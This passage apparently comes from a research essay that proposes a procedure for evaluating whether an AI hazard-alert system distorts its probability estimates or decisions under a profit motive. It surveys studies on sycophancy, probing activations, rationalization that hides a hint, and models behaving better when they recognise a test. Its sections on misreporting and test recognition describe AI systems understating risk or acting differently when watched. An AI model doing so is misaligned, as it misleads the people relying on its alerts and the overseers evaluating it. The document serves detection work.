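The experiments on penalties gave models no reason to prefer one answer, and most of the experiments on goals never stated how bad each error would be. An evaluator who wants to know why a factory's system has stopped sending alerts has to vary both things, separately, on the same evidence. A procedure for doing so could have six steps:

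1. Ask for the probability in one conversation and the decision in another.
2. Change the error costs in both directions.
3. Give someone a reason to prefer one answer, and leave the error costs as they were.
4. Compare the threshold the system uses with the one the costs imply.
5. Compare its probabilities with known outcomes, separately at each level of stakes.
6. Record how hard it searches after welcome and unwelcome findings.

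Researchers have already used some version of most of these steps. The new proposals are to combine them, to state the costs during the preference test, and to check calibration separately at each level of stakes.

### Setting up the test

The evaluator first needs to know the right probability for each log. So's log doesn't have one, because it was meant to be a log that careful readers could disagree about. The evaluator could instead build a statistical model of factories, generate logs from it, and record which factories had a hazard. Yamin and colleagues did much the same for fever and crying in infants. The example below uses three kinds of log, whose evidence makes a hazard 5%, 15% or 30% likely.

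The system states a probability in one conversation and decides whether to alert the board in a separate one, so it cannot pick a number to match its decision. If the system may also refer the log to a person, the evaluator can copy another detail from Yamin and colleagues, who asked the model whether it could make a diagnosis and then which diagnosis it would give if it had to choose. The second answer shows which option a model favors even when it abstains.

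The evaluator then varies the costs. The threshold is 0.10 when a false alarm has a cost of 1 and a miss has a cost of 9, and it rises to 0.20 when the cost of a miss drops to 4. Swapping the original costs, to 9 for a false alarm and 1 for a miss, raises the threshold to 0.90, so the test also needs some logs on which a hazard is 85% or 95% likely. The swap detects a system that has only learned to send more alerts whenever a prompt mentions costs.

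The preference test needs more than a bare instruction to maximize profit, because a model could take that instruction as information about the costs. The longer version that So used listed the costs of both mistakes without amounts, which left the models to guess how the two compared. A better instruction would say that the company's main goal is profit and that the figures of 1 and 9 already include every effect of an error on profit. The comparison prompt needs a neutral instruction of about the same length, because most of the objectives So tried made models more dismissive.

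The evaluator should also reverse the preference, as Betley and colleagues did when they swapped the good and bad causes in their donation bet. For example, the operator could be a contractor who is paid for each inspection. A system that favors its operator would then overestimate hazards, while one that becomes dismissive after any instruction would not.

### Four imaginary systems

The table shows what four systems would report and do. The two that distort divide the odds of a hazard by about 2.8 when given the profit instruction, which would lower a 15% probability to 6%, as in the original factory example. The two that don't adjust to stakes always use a threshold of 0.10.

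| System | Condition | 5% log | 15% log | 30% log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves its threshold | Costs 1:9 | 0.05, silent | 0.15, alert | 0.30, alert |
| | Costs 1:4 | 0.05, silent | 0.15, silent | 0.30, alert |
| | Costs 1:9, profit instruction | 0.05, silent | 0.15, alert | 0.30, alert |
| Distorts | Costs 1:9 | 0.05, silent | 0.15, alert | 0.30, alert |
| | Costs 1:4 | 0.05, silent | 0.15, alert | 0.30, alert |
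| | Costs 1:9, profit instruction | 0.02, silent | 0.06, silent | 0.13, alert |
| Ignores stakes | Costs 1:9 | 0.05, silent | 0.15, alert | 0.30, alert |
| | Costs 1:4 | 0.05, silent | 0.15, alert | 0.30, alert |
| | Costs 1:9, profit instruction | 0.05, silent | 0.15, alert | 0.30, alert |
| Does both | Costs 1:9 | 0.05, silent | 0.15, alert | 0.30, alert |
| | Costs 1:4 | 0.05, silent | 0.15, silent | 0.30, alert |
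| | Costs 1:9, profit instruction | 0.02, silent | 0.06, silent | 0.13, alert |

All four systems behave perfectly when costs are 1:9 and there is no profit instruction, so an evaluator who tested only that condition would approve all of them. Testing at 1:4 reveals the two that don't adjust to costs, and adding the profit instruction reveals the two that distort their judgments.

The system that does both reports only the 30% log to the board, whether it is given 1:4 costs or the profit instruction. Its stated probabilities fall only under the profit instruction, but someone who saw only the alerts might conclude that it had become more cautious about false alarms both times. If the evaluator combines 1:4 costs with the profit instruction, this system sends no alerts, because its stated probability for the 30% log is 0.13, below the threshold of 0.20. The system that only moves its threshold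 would still report that log.

A fifth system could read every log accurately but raise its threshold to 0.20 when it sees the profit instruction. It would send the same alerts as the system that does both, and only its stated probabilities would show that it hadn't misread anything. It would still fail the working test, because the consequences of errors didn't change. Severity ratings like those So collected would not distinguish these two systems.

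Real results would be much noisier than this. If a system's answers to a repeated question had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, 25 repetitions in each condition would be enough to detect a drop from 15% to 6%, because the drop would be about three times its standard error. Five repetitions on one log would be too few to detect it.

### Checking thresholds, calibration and searching

With only three kinds of log, an evaluator can find a range for a system's threshold but not its exact value. A system that sends no alert at a 5% probability and sends one at 15% has a threshold between the two. With more kinds of log, the evaluator can fit a curve and find the probability at which the system sends an alert half the time.

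If the observed threshold doesn't match the computed one, the system may be applying the costs badly or using a distorted probability. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) gives an example of the second problem. Before training, a model that predicts the outcomes of actions worked well with a threshold of 0.23, close to the 0.25 expected when missing a hazard is three times as bad as a false alarm. Training on comparisons inflated its hazard probabilities, and it then wrongly rejected an action in about 13% of cases, up from 1.7%. Raising the threshold to between 0.42 and 0.46 restored the quality of its decisions. Anyone who then checked only the decisions would have found nothing wrong, although the probabilities were still too high for any other use.

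To test the threshold by itself, the evaluator can supply the probability and ask only for the decision, as Moon did with exam-style questions. This is useful but doesn't fully isolate the threshold, because in two of the four model families Moon tested, the model's own assessment of the answer influenced the decision about as much as the probability in the prompt.

Checking calibration takes many more logs. If a system reports a 6% chance of a hazard for each of 200 factory logs when the evidence supports 15%, about 30 of the factories will have a hazard rather than the 12 its reports imply, and chance is unlikely to explain that gap. With 20 logs, the counts would be about 3 and 1, and chance could explain the difference.

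Pooling high-stakes and low-stakes cases can hide a distortion, even in a large sample. Suppose a system reports a 15% chance of a hazard for each of 100 factory logs where a miss would do great harm, and 10 of those factories have a hazard. It also reports 15% for each of 100 logs where a miss would do little harm, and 20 of those factories have one. Overall, 15% of the factories have a hazard, so the system looks perfectly calibrated, but it overestimates the risk in the high-stakes group and underestimates it in the low-stakes group.

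For the search step, the system can open as many files as it likes, and the evaluator randomly chooses whether the first one points to danger or to safety. Both versions should be equally strong evidence. The simplest design treats a missed hazard and a false alarm as equally bad and starts from a 50% chance of a hazard, so that opening another file is equally useful whichever way the first one points. If the profit instruction makes the system open more files only when the first one points to danger, a concern about error can't explain the difference.

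Search records won't reveal every distortion. Betley and colleagues extracted the successive estimates that models wrote down while reasoning about the donation bet. Claude Opus 4.7 kept revising its estimates towards the side that helped the good cause. A Qwen model's estimates differed from the start depending on which side helped the good cause, then changed in much the same way in both cases. A count of opened files might reveal a pattern like Opus's but would miss one like Qwen's.

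### Comparing a model's updates with Bayes' rule

The profit test requires the evidence to stay the same, but an instruction that creates a preference often contains evidence too. For example, a user who says they think a deal will succeed may know something about it, so a model that becomes more confident is not necessarily flattering them. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tried to separate reasonable updating from sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the person it is talking to.

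For an outcome $X$ and a piece of evidence $E$, they asked each model how likely $X$ was to begin with, how likely $E$ would be if $X$ were true, and how likely $E$ would be if $X$ were false. Bayes' rule then gives the probability the model should reach after learning $E$:

$$P^*(X\mid E) = \frac{P(E\mid X)\,P(X)}{P(E\mid X)\,P(X) + P(E\mid \neg X)\,[1-P(X)]}.$$

Suppose that, before reading a factory's log, a model estimates a 10% chance of a hazard. It also estimates that a log like this would appear in 80% of hazardous factories and 50% of safe ones. Together, these estimates imply a probability of about 15% after it reads the log. If it gives 25% instead, it has updated too much given its own estimates, whether or not those estimates are accurate.

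Atwell and colleagues also asked for the updated probability directly, in three conditions. In the prompt, they either stated the evidence as fact, said that a named stranger believed in the outcome because of it, or said that the user did. The tasks were to predict how conversations would end, judge whether actions were moral, and judge whether behavior was socially acceptable in a given country.

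The table shows results for six models. The first column is the typical gap between a model's answer and the one Bayes' rule gives, before anyone expressed an opinion. The other two columns show how far the model's answers moved towards the stated opinion, in log-odds. A shift of 0.07 takes a probability from 50% to 52%, and a shift of 0.62 takes it to 65%.

| Model | Gap from Bayes' rule | Shift when a stranger holds the opinion | Further shift when the user holds it |
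|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 31 points | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 29 points | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 45 points | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 | 26 points | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 20 points | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27 points | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The stranger condition is the most useful part of the design, because a test without it would have counted all the movement in the model's answers as flattery. GPT-4o mini's answers moved by 0.40 in total when the user stated an opinion, but about four-fifths of that movement also occurred when a stranger stated it. The difference between the first two conditions is harder to interpret, because the prompt also changed the evidence from an established fact to someone's reason for a belief. Only the last column compares prompts that differ just in who holds the opinion. Even there, a model could reasonably trust a user more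 than a stranger if the user seemed likely to know the situation better.

All the models Atwell and colleagues tested were far from Bayes' rule before anyone gave an opinion, so an evaluator can't treat every departure from it as a sign of a motive. It is more useful to measure how much the gap changes once someone gives an opinion. Atwell and colleagues found that deference increased the error when a model had already updated too much and usually reduced it when the model had updated too little. This is mostly arithmetic, because they looked at cases where the model moved towards the user's opinion, and moving further in the same direction has to make an overshoot worse. But it does show that a sycophantic model can look more rational than it is.

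They also tried two remedies. The first was to adjust a model's starting probabilities to match known outcomes and scale its updated probabilities to fit. This brought its answers closer to Bayes' rule, but adjusting only the starting probabilities moved them further away. The second was to train the smallest Llama model on its own most consistent answers, which cut the extra shift for users from 1.16 to 0.12. However, the shift for strangers rose from about zero to 0.66, so much of the improvement came from the model deferring to everyone. Another training method, which rewarded the more consistent of two answers, reduced the extra shift for users to 0.41 with a smaller rise for strangers.

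An evaluator could find where a distortion enters by asking the same questions about the factory log, with a profit instruction in place of the user's opinion. If the system's starting probability and its two judgments about the evidence stay the same but its conclusion falls from 15% to 6%, the conclusion no longer follows from its other answers. But the system might also revise the two judgments, saying that such a log would turn up in 40% of hazardous factories and 70% of safe ones. Bayes' rule would then give 6%, and the system would look consistent. The evaluator therefore has to compare each answer with and without the instruction, as well as check that the answers fit together.

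### Looking inside the model

The methods so far rely on a model's behavior, but a researcher with access to its activations can also check whether a model that gave the wrong answer had the information for the right one. Mukherjee and Sitaram studied this in 64 open models that can judge other models' responses (*Opening LLM Judges*, 2026).

Mukherjee and Sitaram's hardest test used pairs of answers in which the worse one looks better, often because it is longer. Fifty of the judges compared the answers in both orders, to cancel any preference for the first or second position. They agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time, which is worse than chance. Mukherjee and Sitaram then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to predict the human label. The probe was right 84.6% of the time, although the judges had not changed.

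Part of this gap arises because always choosing the shorter answer is right about 80% of the time on these pairs, and a probe can learn to do that. After Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length, position and other surface features, the probe's accuracy fell to 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. So the judges' activations did contain information about quality that their verdicts did not reflect, but much less than the original figure suggests.

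The gap also appeared only in some of the tests. Across eight sets of comparisons, probes averaged 72% and verdicts 62.5%, and most of the difference came from the sets where length predicted the right answer. On two tasks where judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric, probes did no better than the judges' own scores. Deciding whether one log deserves an alert is probably more like scoring a single answer than comparing two, so a hazard alarm may not have such a gap.

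Mukherjee and Sitaram edited the activations of 41 judge models. Copying in activations from a run with a different input could change the verdict when done a little over halfway through the network, but reading the activations directly usually gave the final verdict only near the end. They could also remove the judges' bias towards long answers by deleting one direction from the activations. This did not make the judges agree with people more often, which suggests that removing a bias doesn't by itself lead a model to use better evidence.

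They separate three claims that are easy to confuse: that a researcher can decode some information from the activations, that changing the activations changes the verdict, and that the judge used that information to reach its verdict. They have evidence for the first two and leave the third open. Yamin and colleagues caution that the labels used to train a probe bring in outside information. If a probe predicts hazards well, some of its accuracy may come from the knowledge of whoever labeled the logs.

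*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) found similar gaps with a different cause. Some models could not identify whether a person or an AI had written a German text, although probes on their activations could distinguish the two. The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant made these answers worse on average. The same kind of training improved answers about statements containing a negation, such as that a city is not in a certain country, and probes could already distinguish true from false statements in every model. Ordinary training can therefore lead a model to give a wrong answer when its activations contain the right information, even if the model has no preference for that answer.

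For the factory, an evaluator could train a probe on logs with known outcomes and a neutral instruction, then apply it to the same logs with the profit instruction. If the probe still gives 15% while the system reports 6%, the distortion probably occurs when the system turns what it has read into an answer. If the probe's figure falls too, the change may have happened earlier, or the instruction may just have disturbed the probe. Laubrock's results are a reason to check whether the probe still works under the new instruction. Training a model on labeled news articles improved its answers about newspaper texts but reversed them on chat messages, and a probe trained on news also gave reversed answers on chat messages.

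Probes that read a model's activations may also detect a motive more directly. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint that favored one option. They looked for cases where a model followed the hint and then justified its choice without mentioning it. A probe applied before the model had written anything did as well at predicting these cases as another language model that read the whole reasoning trace. A probe applied after the reasoning did better than that language model. Such probes would be useful to a developer, but an outside evaluator often has no access to activations.

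### When stakes are themselves evidence

A critic could object that a careful system should sometimes change its estimate when the stakes change. Factories where an undetected hazard would kill people often handle dangerous materials, and hazards may be more common there. A system that reads "a miss costs 9" might reasonably infer that it is looking at such a factory. Moon acknowledges the related problem that a stated threshold could itself shift a model's beliefs.

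The evaluator can remove most of this ambiguity by stating how common hazards are and explaining that the costs were set at random. The system also has to use the stated figure properly. If the share of factories with hazards rises from 10% to 20%, a log that supported a 15% probability of a hazard should now support about 28%. Laubrock tested this kind of adjustment and found that the raw models changed their answers too little, while most of the assistants changed them too much. An evaluator should therefore measure how a system responds to different base rates before attributing a change in its estimates to the stakes.

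In actual use, the stakes aren't random, and a system told to ignore what they imply about the likelihood of a hazard would be less accurate. The calibration check still works here because it compares the system's estimates with outcomes. If high-stakes factories do have more hazards, estimates that rise with the stakes will match what happens. When the estimates rise without any increase in hazards, the stakes are distorting the system's judgment.

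### Misreporting and recognizing the test

A system might also state a low probability to avoid triggering an unwelcome alert. Asking for the probability in a separate conversation makes this harder but not impossible, since the system can still guess why someone wants to know how dangerous a factory is.

The distinction matters less to the board than to the developer. If the system reports 6% for logs that warrant 15%, the figure is wrong whether or not the system believes it, and the calibration check finds the error in both cases. The developer also needs to choose a remedy, and a system that hides an accurate estimate needs a different one from a system that has misread the logs. If the stated figure falls to 6% but the system still acts as though the probability were 15%, it has probably changed its statement rather than its estimate. If it also acts as though the probability were 6%,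 only examining the model's internals is likely to show which happened, and even that may be inconclusive.

Models may also behave better because they recognize a test. When Betley and colleagues began the donation prompt with a sentence saying it was part of an evaluation, the bias fell on average. Most closed-weight models rarely mentioned being tested, though the researchers usually saw only summaries of their reasoning. About 5% of Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning traces showed signs that it recognized a test. Kimi and Qwen models mentioned being tested much more often.

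A table of invented costs looks like a test, so the evaluator can hide it among ordinary company documents and use logs that resemble real ones. Because each conversation is separate, the system can't notice that it has seen the same log before. It also helps to run some logs with an explicit notice that this is a test. If the notice makes the system much less biased, the results without the notice may still understate its bias, because it may have recognized some of those tests too. For the same reason, finding a bias is more convincing than finding none.

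### Disputed costs

The workers may think a missed hazard is nine times as bad as a false alarm, while the managers think four times is closer. No experiment will settle that disagreement, but the evaluator can carry out most of the procedure without resolving it. Given the same evidence, the stated probability should stay at 15% under either figure, so the evaluator can look for distortion by checking whether it changes.

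The evaluator needs to know the costs of errors only to compute a threshold to compare with the observed one. Where people disagree about those costs, it is better to work out what the observed threshold implies about them. If a system starts sending alerts at a probability of $t$, it is acting as though a miss were $(1-t)/t$ times as bad as a false alarm. A threshold of 0.20 implies that a miss is four times as bad, and a threshold of 0.05 implies nineteen times. The evaluator can give that figure to the workers and managers, who can debate it without reading any logs. This works only if the system's probabilities are accurate, so the calibration check has to come first.

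### What the procedure cannot settle

An evaluator can test only for preferences they think of. A system that ignores an instruction about profit might still judge software from its own developer more leniently, and nobody would find out unless they compared logs that named different developers.

A constant preference is harder to detect. Suppose training has made a system reluctant to bring bad news to anyone. Its estimates will be too low by the same amount with or without the profit instruction, so comparing them will show no change. A calibration check will show that the estimates are too low, but that could also be because the system knows little about factories. Reversing which answer counts as bad news could help, though for some questions there is no natural way to do that.

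Measuring calibration also requires outcomes that someone can eventually check. Generated logs provide such outcomes, but the system may behave differently on real logs. In a real factory, staff who fix a fault after an alert may never learn whether it would have hurt anyone. Questions that come up only once, such as whether a proposed merger will fail, may have no comparable cases to count.

The results also describe how a system tends to behave, so they can't fully explain a particular decision. Betley and colleagues could estimate what share of a model's answers were biased, but not which ones. Suppose the board learns in June that the system said nothing about a hazard in March, and reruns the March log a hundred times with the profit instruction and a hundred times without it. If the system stays silent 80 times with the instruction and 30 times without it, the instruction clearly makes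 silence more likely, but the system might have stayed silent in March even without the instruction.
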